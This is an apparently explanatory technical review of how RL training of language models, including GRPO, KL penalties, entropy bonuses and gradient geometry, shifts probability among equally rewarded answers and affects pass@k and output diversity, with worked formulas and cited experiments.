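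Reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@k. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the original model. It gained five questions and lost one, a difference that could be due to chance.

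The training method also affects what happens to all-correct groups. The final scores in the overtraining study match those of its run with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method. That run used rewards of +1 and −1, and its baseline was a running average of past rewards rather than the current group's average. At a success rate of 77%, the average reward is 0.54, so each response in an all-correct group would get an advantage of about +0.46. Training would then make all eight responses more likely, even though their rewards are identical.

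The researchers tested the effect of these updates with a related method that gives less weight to correct responses but still learns from all-correct groups. Removing those groups from training raised final pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.6% on OlympiadBench and from 77.9% to 80.2% on MinervaMath, but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.5% and from 38.9% to 32.6%, respectively. They also tried training only on groups with a particular number of correct responses. Training on groups with higher success rates, including all-correct groups, reduced pass@256 below the untrained model's level on the harder benchmarks.

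These experiments provide the most direct evidence that a policy can change even when the responses in a group all earn the same reward. They do not show that all-correct groups cause the whole decline in pass@k, since GRPO gets no reward signal from these groups and its pass@256 on MATH-500 still fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. Removing the all-correct groups also left fewer responses to learn from, which may explain part of the difference. Each result comes from a single training run, and small changes in pass@256 are unreliable. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts before training and never afterwards may have the same true success rate as before.

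## What do a KL penalty and an entropy bonus do when the reward is flat?

When every response in a group earns the same reward, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus can still change the policy, because neither depends on the reward. A KL penalty pushes the policy to keep tied responses in the proportions they had under the reference policy, while an entropy bonus pushes it to make them equally likely.

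### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the objective with a KL penalty of weight β is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ref(y) )

where r(y) is the reward of response y. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise this total. Extra probability on y changes the total at the rate

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / ref(y) ) − β

so this rate must be the same for every response. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

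π(y) = ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a standard result, and no other policy does as well. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, note that the objective differs only by a constant from a negative KL divergence between π and this optimum. That divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical.

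If two responses earn the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. So if the reference policy gives one answer nine times as often as another with the same reward, the best policy does too, whatever the value of β. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point this out for equally correct responses in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*.

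For example, a reference policy might solve a problem by algebra 45% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, and get it wrong the other 50%. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

| | Algebra, correct | Geometry, correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 65.8% | 7.3% | 26.9% |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 89.4% | 9.9% | 0.7% |
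| Limit as β approaches 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The ratio of algebra to geometry is 9 to 1 in every row. As β shrinks, the wrong answers disappear and the policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on success, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every wrong answer. (A quantilizer, a decision rule from alignment writing, similarly samples from the best part of a reference distribution.) If β is exactly zero, 9 to 1 is no better than any other split between algebra and geometry.

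### How close to the ceiling the policy settles

The same formula determines how often the best policy succeeds. For a reward of 1 or 0, it gives

log-odds of success = log-odds under the reference policy + 1/β

A strong enough KL penalty can keep a policy well below the maximum reward. If the reference policy has a 1% success rate, its log-odds are −4.6. With β at 0.1, the best policy has log-odds of 5.4 and a success rate of 99.6%. Doubling β to 0.2 lowers the log-odds to 0.4 and the success rate to 60%.

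Developers usually use much smaller weights. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, which adds 25 to the log-odds of success, so the best policy succeeds more than half the time if the reference policy succeeds more than once in about 70 billion attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001, which adds 1,000. At these weights, an exact KL penalty would have no visible effect on the success rate for any prompt that the model can sometimes solve.

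GRPO weakens the KL penalty further. Near the maximum reward, GRPO with groups of eight pushes the policy towards success about 2.6 times as strongly as plain policy gradient does, so an exact KL penalty acts as if its weight were about 2.6 times smaller.

A different training goal can make the same penalty much more restrictive. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the best policy when training maximises pass@k instead of the average reward. It has the same form, but an effective weight replaces β:

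β / ( k · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ )

Here p is the success rate of the best policy itself. The effective weight becomes very large as p approaches 1, where pass@k can hardly improve. For k = 8 and β = 0.1, the equation gives a final success rate of about 35% for a prompt with a reference success rate of 1%, which is enough for a pass@8 of 97%. A prompt that starts at 90% stays at 90%. Under the ordinary objective with the same β, the two prompts would reach 99.6% and more than 99.999%, respectively.

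### What the penalty does in an all-correct group

In an all-correct group, the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, including towards the reference policy's mistakes. Failures then become more common, and the reward pushes back when one turns up in a group. In the one-number model from earlier, the reward under plain policy gradient pushes the log-odds up with average strength p(1 − p), and the penalty pulls them down with strength

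β · p(1 − p) · (current log-odds − reference log-odds)

The reward gradient and the KL penalty's gradient cancel when the log-odds of success are 1/β above the reference policy's, which is the optimum again. In training, they balance because many all-correct groups each pull the policy back slightly, while a few mixed groups push it hard towards success.

The KL penalty also affects the choice between answers with equal reward, but only weakly. If a policy that always succeeds has moved from a 9-to-1 split between two answers to an even one, the KL divergence is 0.51. With a β of 0.04, returning to the 9-to-1 split improves the objective as much as a 2-percentage-point increase in the success rate would. With a β of 0.001, the improvement is equivalent to a 0.05-point increase.

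The KL penalty is even smaller when the policy shifts towards the more common answer. Dropping the rarer answer altogether gives a divergence of log(1/0.9), or 0.105. The pull towards restoring that answer also weakens as the answer becomes rarer, because of the same softmax factor that weakens the reward signal. At 999 to 1, the pull back towards 9 to 1 is more than a hundred times weaker than it is from an even split. The best policy still keeps uncommon correct answers, but the penalty does little to restore one that the policy has nearly lost.

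*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines GRPO training, with a default KL weight of 0.001, on 190 MATH problems whose rewards were flat. The researchers chose problems for which 512 sampled responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were either all correct or all wrong. During training, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. The researchers conclude that such problems mainly limit how far the policy moves and do little to improve its abilities.

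This is what the formulas predict, but the test is limited. The 190 problems mix all-correct and all-wrong cases, and the paper gives no breakdown. Also, a policy that starts at the reference policy has a KL gradient of zero, so it would stay there even without a penalty. A stronger test would start from a policy that had already drifted, train it only on all-correct problems, and check whether its tied answers returned to their earlier proportions.

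Some developers also update the reference policy during training, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) shows that if training reaches the optimum each time, m rounds with weight β have the same effect as one round with weight β/m. Tied answers still keep their original proportions in this ideal case. In a real run, any drift during one round becomes part of the next reference policy, and the penalty then acts to preserve the drifted proportions.

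### Does real training follow the formula?

Song and Zhu tested the formula on Qwen3.5-9B with two simple tasks. In one, the model chose which of eight safety tests came next. In the other, it moved between twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. With so few options, they could measure the probability of each choice directly, from 4,096 samples per starting point after each of eight training rounds.

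The formula predicted the change in every probability from the untrained model's choices and the known rewards. Its predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task. This agreement required fitting one number per task, because training had stopped well short of the optimum. The model behaved as if the KL weight were 3.0 times its nominal value in one task and 3.5 times in the other. The experiment supports the formula as a description of how rewards shift a model's choices, but it did not test tied answers separately.

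Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested tied rewards in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, where two separate regions earned the same reward and the starting policy slightly favoured one of them. GRPO kept both regions whenever the KL weight was above zero. A form of self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, ended up in a single region at every KL weight. The copy is more likely to be shown a common answer and then favours responses that resemble it, so the method's optimum can make a 9-to-1 split more extreme.

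In larger experiments, however, Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report that accuracy collapsed late in training for Qwen and Phi models. GRPO with a KL penalty eventually collapsed too. They attribute this to the policy concentrating on a single reasoning strategy, and they prove that a KL penalty cannot prevent such concentration when the best strategy's reward exceeds the others' by a large enough margin relative to β.

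Their theorem doesn't apply to an exact tie, where there is no lead, but different methods rarely have exactly the same success rate. Suppose algebra works 99% of the time and geometry 95%, and the model can choose a method but can't avoid occasional mistakes. The average rewards then differ by 0.04, so the optimum multiplies the ratio of algebra to geometry by exp(0.04/β). This factor is 2.7 when β is 0.04 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ when β is 0.001. A very small KL weight can therefore preserve exactly tied responses and still eliminate a method that is slightly less reliable.

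A second experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which several routes were valid but some were shorter and easier. The GRPO model used relatively few kinds of route, even though its objective included a KL penalty. Adding a reward for variety increased the number significantly.

### Some code penalises a different quantity

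Training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, and many put the estimate directly into the loss and differentiate it. Tang and Munos found that this produces the wrong gradient. It accounts for the effect of a change in the weights on the estimate for a given response, but leaves out the effect on how often the model produces that response.

The effect depends on which estimate the program uses:

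| Estimate for a sampled response | Average value | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/ref) | Correct | Zero |
| log(π/ref) + ref/π − 1 | Correct | That of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped |
| ½ · (log(π/ref))² | Biased | Correct |

With log(π/ref), the program adds noise to the update and no pull towards the reference policy at all. When Tang and Munos tried this on a toy problem with 100 outputs, the policy drifted further from the reference over time. The second estimate is popular because it is less noisy, and it appears in published descriptions of GRPO. It does pull towards the reference policy, but with rewards included it leads to a different optimum:

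π(y) = β · ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tied answers still keep their reference proportions, because they have the same r(y). The success rate changes, however. For a prompt with a reference success rate of 1%, this optimum succeeds about 90% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 99.6% under the intended penalty, and 80% at β = 0.2 instead of 60%. When β is small, the failure rate is roughly β times the reference policy's failure rate. At 0.04, that would leave the policy failing about 4% of the time on this prompt, where the intended penalty would leave almost no failures.

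These figures assume plain policy gradient and treat each response as a single unit. Implementations usually calculate the penalty token by token, which ignores how an early token affects the penalties for later ones. Tang and Munos show that combining this shortcut with the popular estimate doesn't give the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

The error made little difference when Tang and Munos used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on MATH. For a given distance from the reference policy, the popular estimate and the correct gradient produced similar rewards. The two divergences are nearly equal when the policies are close, and they suspect that longer runs could show a larger difference. In a separate experiment, they trained a model of the same size to match one with 70 billion weights. The two models started far apart,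 and training with the popular estimate made little progress.

### The best policy under an entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus of weight τ and no KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − τ · Σ π(y) · log π(y)

The derivation is the same as before but without the reference policy, and it gives

π(y) = exp( r(y) / τ ) / Z

All correct responses now have the same probability, so a 9-to-1 split becomes an even one. Each wrong response has exp(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. This factor is tiny when τ is small, but there may be so many wrong responses that their total probability is still substantial.

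If there are a million wrong outputs for each correct one, the odds of success are exp(1/τ) divided by a million. Doubling the weight τ from 0.05 to 0.1 then lowers the best policy's success rate from 99.8% to 2%.

Lochab and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 5.2 that the best policy under an entropy bonus spreads its probability evenly over the correct responses. In the exact solution, the correct responses do have equal probability, but every wrong response also keeps some probability at any positive τ. The theorem therefore holds exactly only when the policies being compared never answer wrongly, or in the limit as τ approaches zero.

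Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a bound that covers the same problem. Once training has fully converged, the reward lost to the entropy bonus is at most

τ · log( number of possible responses / number of optimal responses )

For the example with a million wrong outputs per correct one, the bound is 0.69 at τ = 0.05 and 1.38 at τ = 0.1. The actual losses are 0.002 and 0.98, so the bound holds but is loose. Shen's explanation for the weak results of entropy bonuses in language models is that the number of possible responses is so large. If one token sequence in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were correct, τ would have to be below about 0.0004 for the best policy to succeed even half the time. (A program that averages entropy over the tokens instead of adding it up applies a much weaker bonus at the same τ.)

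Shen also ran a small simulation with 100,000 possible actions. The entropy bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were.

On its own, the entropy bonus favours a uniform distribution over all token sequences. A trained language model starts far from that distribution and may never get near it, but movement towards it still matters. In the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, training on the entropy bonus alone eventually produced random text.

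Some training runs use both terms. The best policy is then proportional to

ref(y)^( β/(β + τ) ) · exp( r(y) / (β + τ) )

If the two weights are equal, the exponent on the reference probability is one half, and a 9-to-1 split becomes 3 to 1.

### Entropy bonuses in practice

Developers add entropy bonuses mainly to keep a model trying different responses. Shen proves that the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, so a policy with almost no randomness gets almost no gradient to learn from. But training with a fixed bonus can become unstable. When Shen trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way, entropy was steady for about 175 steps and then began to fluctuate sharply, while test scores stopped improving.

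*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a longer run with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, where entropy rose suddenly after step 1500. Compared with GRPO alone, the bonus raised single-attempt accuracy on two of four maths benchmarks and lowered it on the other two. A steep change like the one between τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1 in the example above may be one reason a fixed weight is hard to choose, though neither paper tests this.

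Cheng and colleagues propose adding an entropy term to each token's advantage instead. They cap the term at half the size of the original advantage so that it can't turn a penalty into a reward. When every sampled answer in a GRPO group is correct, the original advantage is zero, so the cap is also zero and the term has no effect on that prompt, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus continues to act.

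Shen's alternative, called AEnt, keeps the entropy bonus in the objective but changes it in two ways. At each step, it removes the least likely tokens (a third or a quarter of the vocabulary, depending on the experiment) and calculates entropy only over the rest. It also raises the bonus's weight during training when the measured entropy falls below a chosen range, and lowers it when entropy rises above that range.

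Averaging Shen's scores over six maths benchmarks gives the following results, using the best saved version of the model from each run.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| GRPO with fixed entropy bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 |
| AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 |

AEnt did best on average for both models, by about two percentage points over the fixed bonus, but it is less clear why. Removing a third of a 100,000-token vocabulary only reduces the logarithm of its size from 11.5 to 11.1, so Shen's bound on the lost reward would barely change. Shen doesn't analyze the clamped version theoretically. In a separate comparison, adjusting the weight didn't raise the score, but it prevented a surge in entropy and kept responses shorter. None of these tests measured whether tied correct answers became more evenly distributed.

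### Which training recipes still include these terms?

Many recipes published in 2025 and 2026 omit the KL penalty, the entropy bonus, or both. *DeepSeek-R1* and the study of zero-variance problems both kept a KL penalty. DAPO has none, and Matrenok and colleagues explain that some recent methods leave it out to let the policy move further from its starting point. They also cite work in which a carefully designed penalty improved both reasoning and stability.

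Entropy bonuses seem less common. Shen lists GRPO, DAPO and several related methods as having none, unlike older reinforcement learning for games and robotics. The one-problem experiments by Wang and colleagues are an exception, since their standard objective included both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Cheng and colleagues mention other work from 2025 that added an entropy bonus.

The name of a training recipe is therefore not enough to predict what happens on a saturated prompt. Two GRPO runs with the same reward can differ in whether they include a KL penalty, how strong it is, how the code estimates it and whether the reference policy changes. If a run has neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, nothing in its objective favours one tied answer over another. Nicolicioiu and colleagues expect such a policy to stay fairly close to the reference anyway, because training starts from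 the reference and rarely runs to convergence.

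## Which solution does gradient descent prefer by itself?

Even without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the average policy-gradient update can change the proportions of tied answers while it removes wrong ones. Whether it does depends on how the form of gradient descent measures the size of a step. In one form, training ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting policy, so tied answers keep their original proportions. In another, the answer that was most common at the start displaces the others.

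### The argument for staying close

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 repeatedly filters out the policy's wrong answers and then moves the policy towards the remaining ones.

To see why filtering keeps the policy close, write KL(q‖π) for the KL divergence of a distribution q from the policy π, and π(S) for the total probability of the correct answers. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

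KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖filtered π) − log π(S)

where "filtered π" is the policy after discarding wrong answers and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only if q is the filtered policy. The filtered policy is therefore the closest perfect policy to the current one.

In the earlier example, a policy solved a problem by algebra 45% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, and failed the other 50%. Filtering out the failures gives 90% algebra and 10% geometry, with a divergence of 0.69 from the starting policy. The divergence would be 0.80 for a policy that used only algebra, 1.20 for an even split, and 3.00 for only geometry.

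The second operation is imitation. With raw rewards, the average policy gradient is the sum over answers y of π(y) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y). Wrong answers drop out because their reward is zero, so the gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for imitating samples from the filtered policy. (Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average.) If the imitation were exact and the model could represent any distribution, a single round would turn 45/5/50 into 90/10 and training would be finished. The KL-penalised optimum approaches the same distribution as β approaches zero.

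Theorem 5.2 in *RL's Razor* extends the argument to models that can represent only some distributions. Policy gradient converges to the representable perfect policy closest in KL to the starting policy if several conditions hold. The representable policies must form an exponential family, roughly a softmax over scores that are linear in the parameters. The family must include a perfect policy, and every policy in it must give every answer nonzero probability. Each round of imitation must be exact, or the errors over all rounds must add up to a finite total.

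Two of these conditions conflict if read literally, because a softmax policy never quite reaches the maximum reward, so the theorem can at best describe a limit. A finite total error isn't quite enough either, because one inaccurate early round could change the split from 9-to-1 to even, and exact rounds after that would preserve the even split. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family and may not reach the closest solution exactly.

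### What trained models forget

*RL's Razor* tests closeness through its effect on older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty with supervised training on example answers. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, supervised training damaged earlier abilities much more than reinforcement learning, which left them nearly unchanged.

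The divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a language model forgot with an R² of 0.71 (1 would be perfect prediction). In a smaller experiment, a simple image network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so a picture of a 4 had five correct labels: 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. There, the divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.34 for the total change in the network's weights.

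Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning here trains the model on its own answers, and on wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers trained on the chemistry questions with four methods, one for each combination. A method that used only the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like supervised training. So learning from its own answers kept the model close to its starting point.

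For the digit task, the closest perfect distribution can be calculated for each image. A model trained with supervision on labels drawn from that distribution forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had reached the closest perfect policy, the two should have forgotten about the same amount, so it probably ended near that policy without reaching it.

### The argument that common answers win

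Lochab and colleagues come to the opposite conclusion about tied answers. In their Theorem 4.3, each answer has its own score, and every correct response in a group of K gets the same advantage A⁺. The average change in log( π(y₁)/π(y₂) ) for two correct answers is then

η · A⁺ · K · ( π(y₁) − π(y₂) )

A group contains K · π(y) copies of answer y on average, and each copy raises that answer's score by η · A⁺. The push per copy is the same for both answers, but the more common one has more copies. (Each copy also slightly lowers the scores of all answers in proportion to their probabilities. These effects cancel in GRPO because the advantages in a group sum to zero.)

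In a simulation of GRPO with 20 possible answers, three were correct. When the recorded probabilities of those three started in the ratio 4:2:1, the entropy among them fell from 87% of its maximum to about 16% over 300 steps. When the ratio was a milder 1.5:1.2:1, it fell from 99% to about 32%. The correct answer that was most likely at the start was still the most likely at the end in all five runs from each start. The simulation sampled groups of answers at random, so noise may have added to the average drift.

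Lochab and colleagues conclude that the gap widens at an accelerating rate. This would be true if A⁺ stayed constant, but A⁺ is zero in an all-correct group, and near the reward ceiling almost every group is all correct.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact equation for plain gradient ascent with very small steps. The log-ratio of answers i and j changes at the rate

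π(i) · A(i) − π(j) · A(j)

If both answers are correct, each has an advantage equal to the failure rate f, or 1 minus the success rate. The rate of change is then f · ( π(i) − π(j) ). This drift shrinks as f falls, so for tied correct answers the ratio grows much more slowly than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues infer. They also infer that collapse onto one answer is inevitable.

They also tested GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. The policy put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by how often the outcome occurs, so common outcomes lose their advantage. With that change, the policy spread its probability over all four regions.

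### Plain and natural gradients

Plain gradient ascent finds the direction that raises the average reward most for a given change in the scores. Natural gradient ascent finds the direction that raises it most for a given change in the probabilities, using KL divergence to measure small changes. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each answer, the two methods change the score of answer y as follows:

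plain gradient: π(y) · A(y)

natural gradient: A(y)

Two answers with equal reward have the same advantage, so the natural gradient adds the same amount to both logits and the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. The plain gradient multiplies each increase by the answer's probability, π(y), so the logit of the more probable answer rises more.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a natural-gradient flow and find that GRPO keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers constant. Nothing in this flow restores those proportions after a disturbance, so they expect noise to erode diversity over time.

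Their result for STaR, which retrains a model on its own correct answers, is different. In their analysis, the log-ratio of two correct answers a and b grows at the rate (π(a) − π(b)) / π(S), so the more likely answer comes to dominate. This drift doesn't fade at the reward ceiling. But by the filtering argument in *RL's Razor*, a model that imitated its own correct answers exactly would keep their ratio unchanged. The prediction therefore depends on how one represents the retraining step, as well as on which answers the model trains on.

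In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) prove a related result for tasks with many steps. They measure the distance between two policies by the KL divergence at each state, weighted by how often the first policy visits it. A natural-gradient flow that maximises reward alone passes through the same policies as training with this distance as a penalty whose weight gradually falls to zero. At time t, the policy is the optimum for a penalty of weight 1/t.

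In the algebra example, natural-gradient flow at time 5 reaches exactly the optimum given earlier for β = 0.2. Müller and Cayci show that the flow converges to what they call the generalised maximum-entropy optimal policy. With a single prompt and a starting policy that gives every answer equal probability, this policy splits all the probability evenly among the correct answers.

Language-model training matches neither method exactly, because it computes plain gradients for the weights and Adam then rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. If each answer had its own score and the gradients were exact, Adam would raise the scores of two tied answers at nearly the same rate, roughly preserving the ratio of their probabilities. When answers are sampled, a rare answer's score gets no push in most batches and a large push occasionally, so Adam moves it less than a common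 answer's. This comparison is only a rough guide, since a network has no separate weight for each answer.

### Three answers worked through

The algebra example is small enough to solve. Treat algebra, geometry and failure as three single answers with their own scores, and call their probabilities a, b and f. Under plain gradient flow,

d log(a/b) / dt = f · (a − b)

df / dt = −f² · ( (1 − f)² + a² + b² )

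where t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. Late in training a is close to 1 and both b and f are small, so the bracket in the second equation is close to 2. The failure rate then falls as 1/(2t). Substituting this into the first equation gives a log-ratio that grows as half the logarithm of t, so geometry's share falls as 1/√t.

Solving the equations numerically confirms both rates. The shares in this table are geometry's percentage of the correct answers.

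| Failure rate | Time, plain gradient | Geometry's share, plain | Time, natural gradient | Geometry's share, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 7.0 | 3.9% | 2.2 | 10% |
| 1% | 55 | 1.2% | 4.6 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 510 | 0.39% | 6.9 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 5,021 | 0.13% | 9.2 | 10% |

Between the last two rows, the plain gradient takes 9.8 times as long to cut the failure rate tenfold, and geometry's share falls by a factor of 3.1, which is √9.8. Geometry loses most of its share before the failure rate reaches 1%. Its share keeps falling after that, but each further drop takes far longer.

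Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives an exact relationship between the split and the failure rate:

g³ / (1 − g²)² = C · (1 − f) / f

Here g is algebra's share of the correct answers minus geometry's, and the starting policy determines the constant C. GRPO follows the same curve on average but moves along it faster near the maximum reward, because on a single prompt it multiplies all the pushes by a common factor.

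Under this formula, collapse depends heavily on the starting policy. With the same 9-to-1 split but an initial success rate of 1% instead of 50%, geometry's share is only 0.13% by the time the failure rate reaches 1%. A prompt that needs more learning therefore loses more variety. But if the policy starts with a success rate of 50% and algebra leads by only 51 to 49, the split is still about 55 to 45 at a failure rate of 1%, and 69 to 31 at 0.01%. In this model, an answer with a small lead eventually takes over, but that could take far longer than any real training run.

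The forgetting experiments don't settle the disagreement, because they measured KL(original‖trained), which includes changes in the wrong answers as well as changes in the split between correct ones. In the example, at a failure rate of 1%, this divergence is 1.68 for the plain-gradient policy, which has nearly lost geometry, and 1.61 for a policy that kept the 9-to-1 split. A model can therefore stay close to the original by this measure and still lose most of its rarer solutions.

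The convergence proof in *RL's Razor* requires the imitation errors to have a finite total over all rounds, and plain gradient ascent doesn't meet this condition when each answer has a separate score. In that setting, the imitation error in each round is at least the remaining failure rate. Under plain gradient ascent, the failure rate falls as 1/(2t), and the sum of these terms grows without limit. Under the natural gradient, failures fall exponentially and the total is finite.

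### When prompts share weights

When prompts share weights, the change in the log-ratio of two tied answers to prompt x is a sum over all training prompts x′ and responses y′:

η · Σ π(y′ | x′) · A(x′, y′) · overlap

The overlap is the dot product of the gradient of the log-ratio on x and the gradient of log π(y′ | x′). It's positive if making y′ more likely on x′ also makes the first tied answer more likely on x relative to the second. Other prompts would have zero overlap in the three-answer example, but in a network their overlap is usually nonzero, and their contribution doesn't fade when the reward on x reaches its maximum.

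As an extreme case, suppose a single number sets the model's preference for algebra over geometry on two prompts. Both methods always work on the first prompt, but only algebra works on the second. If the model starts at 90% algebra on both, training raises algebra to 99.9% on the second prompt and so reduces geometry from 10% to 0.1% on the first, even though every group on the first prompt is all correct. The natural gradient doesn't prevent this, because the model can't change its preference on one prompt without changing it on the other. Staying close to the starting policy doesn't preserve geometry either, since this model's only perfect policies use algebra on both prompts.

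Responses to the same prompt share weights too, because the same model writes them token by token. Suppose the first token selects one of two methods and later tokens determine whether the solution is correct. If both methods are equally reliable, the average update doesn't change the choice between them, since both earn the same average reward. But training samples the more common method more often, so the model may become more reliable at it. That method then earns a higher average reward, which makes it more common still. This effect disappears if training improves both methods equally, as practice at basic arithmetic might.

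### Inputs outside the training set

Gradient descent also influences what a policy does on inputs it never met in training. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied this question in a control problem simple enough for exact proofs. The state of the system is a list of numbers, x, and the controller tries to bring it to zero. At each step the next state is

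A · x + B · u, with control u = K · x

where A and B are fixed matrices that describe the system, and training adjusts the matrix K. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states over a fixed number of steps. Control is free and can push the state in any direction, so the best controller reaches zero in one step.

The starting states used in training didn't cover every direction, so infinitely many controllers had the lowest possible training cost. They differed only in the directions missing from training. K started at zero, so the untrained controller did nothing in any state.

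Whether training improves the controller in a missing direction depends on which states the controller visits on the way to zero. Each update to K is a sum of terms, one per visited state, and the term for a state has no effect in directions perpendicular to that state.

For example, suppose the state consists of two numbers and training always starts at (1, 0). If the system stays where it is without control, training never visits the second direction, so the final controller does nothing when the system starts at (0, 1).

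Suppose instead that the uncontrolled system swaps the two numbers at every step, so that (1, 0) leads to (0, 1). Let α be the length of the state one step after (1, 0), and β the length one step after (0, 1). Both are 1 before training. Over two steps, with B as the identity matrix, the training cost is

1 + α² + α²β²

Gradient descent with small steps brings α to 0 but leaves β at about 0.75. The controller has partly learned what to do from (0, 1), although no training run started there. It stops improving from (0, 1) once α is zero, because the training runs no longer reach that state and so provide no learning signal for it.

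Razin and colleagues prove that the controller doesn't extrapolate at all if training explores too little, and they construct a system in which it extrapolates perfectly. For randomly generated systems with arbitrary training states, they prove that it extrapolates to some extent on average, and with high probability if the state has many dimensions. They also observed extrapolation in experiments with non-linear systems and neural-network controllers.

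Policy gradient therefore doesn't find the smallest K that solves the training problem. That controller would do nothing in the missing directions. Gradient descent from zero does find the smallest solution in linear prediction.

In a language model, the closest thing to a visited state is a partial response it writes during training. A model that tries many approaches to a problem practises continuing from more kinds of partial response, which might help explain why training on the single sail problem improved scores on other problems. But because the weights are shared, training can also change the model's behaviour on text unlike anything it wrote in training. The forgetting experiments in *RL's Razor* measured this effect on unrelated benchmarks, and it was small for reinforcement learning.

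## What still moves the policy when no term of the objective does?

The equations for plain and natural gradients describe the average update. A training run estimates each update from a few sampled responses, uses an optimiser that combines it with earlier gradients, and applies the result to weights that every prompt shares. All three can change how a policy answers a saturated prompt, even without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The size of this drift depends mostly on how the training program computes its baseline and on what else is in the training set.

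### Sampling noise and genetic drift

Sampling noise resembles genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. Suppose half of a population of 100 carries one variant and half carries another, and neither variant helps survival. Each new generation inherits from randomly chosen parents, so the split might move to 54–46 by luck. The next generation then starts from 54–46, and nothing pulls it back to even. Eventually one variant dies out. In the Wright–Fisher model, a standard description of this process, a variant's share q changes in each generation by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation

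√( q(1 − q) / N )

where N is the size of the population. For an even split in a population of 100, that is 5 percentage points.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar apply the same equation to training, with a batch of B responses in place of the population. If q is one answer's share of two tied answers, and reward doesn't favour either, their update is

new q = q + η · (share of that answer in the batch − q)

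In their analysis, GRPO keeps the proportions of tied answers fixed on average, so random changes in those proportions add up until only a few answers remain. They simulated a policy with 12 possible responses, eight of them correct, and counted a run as collapsed once a single response had at least 75% of the probability and its type of solution had at least 90%. The median GRPO run took about 4,700 updates to collapse with batches of 16, while no run collapsed within 5,000 updates with batches of 64.

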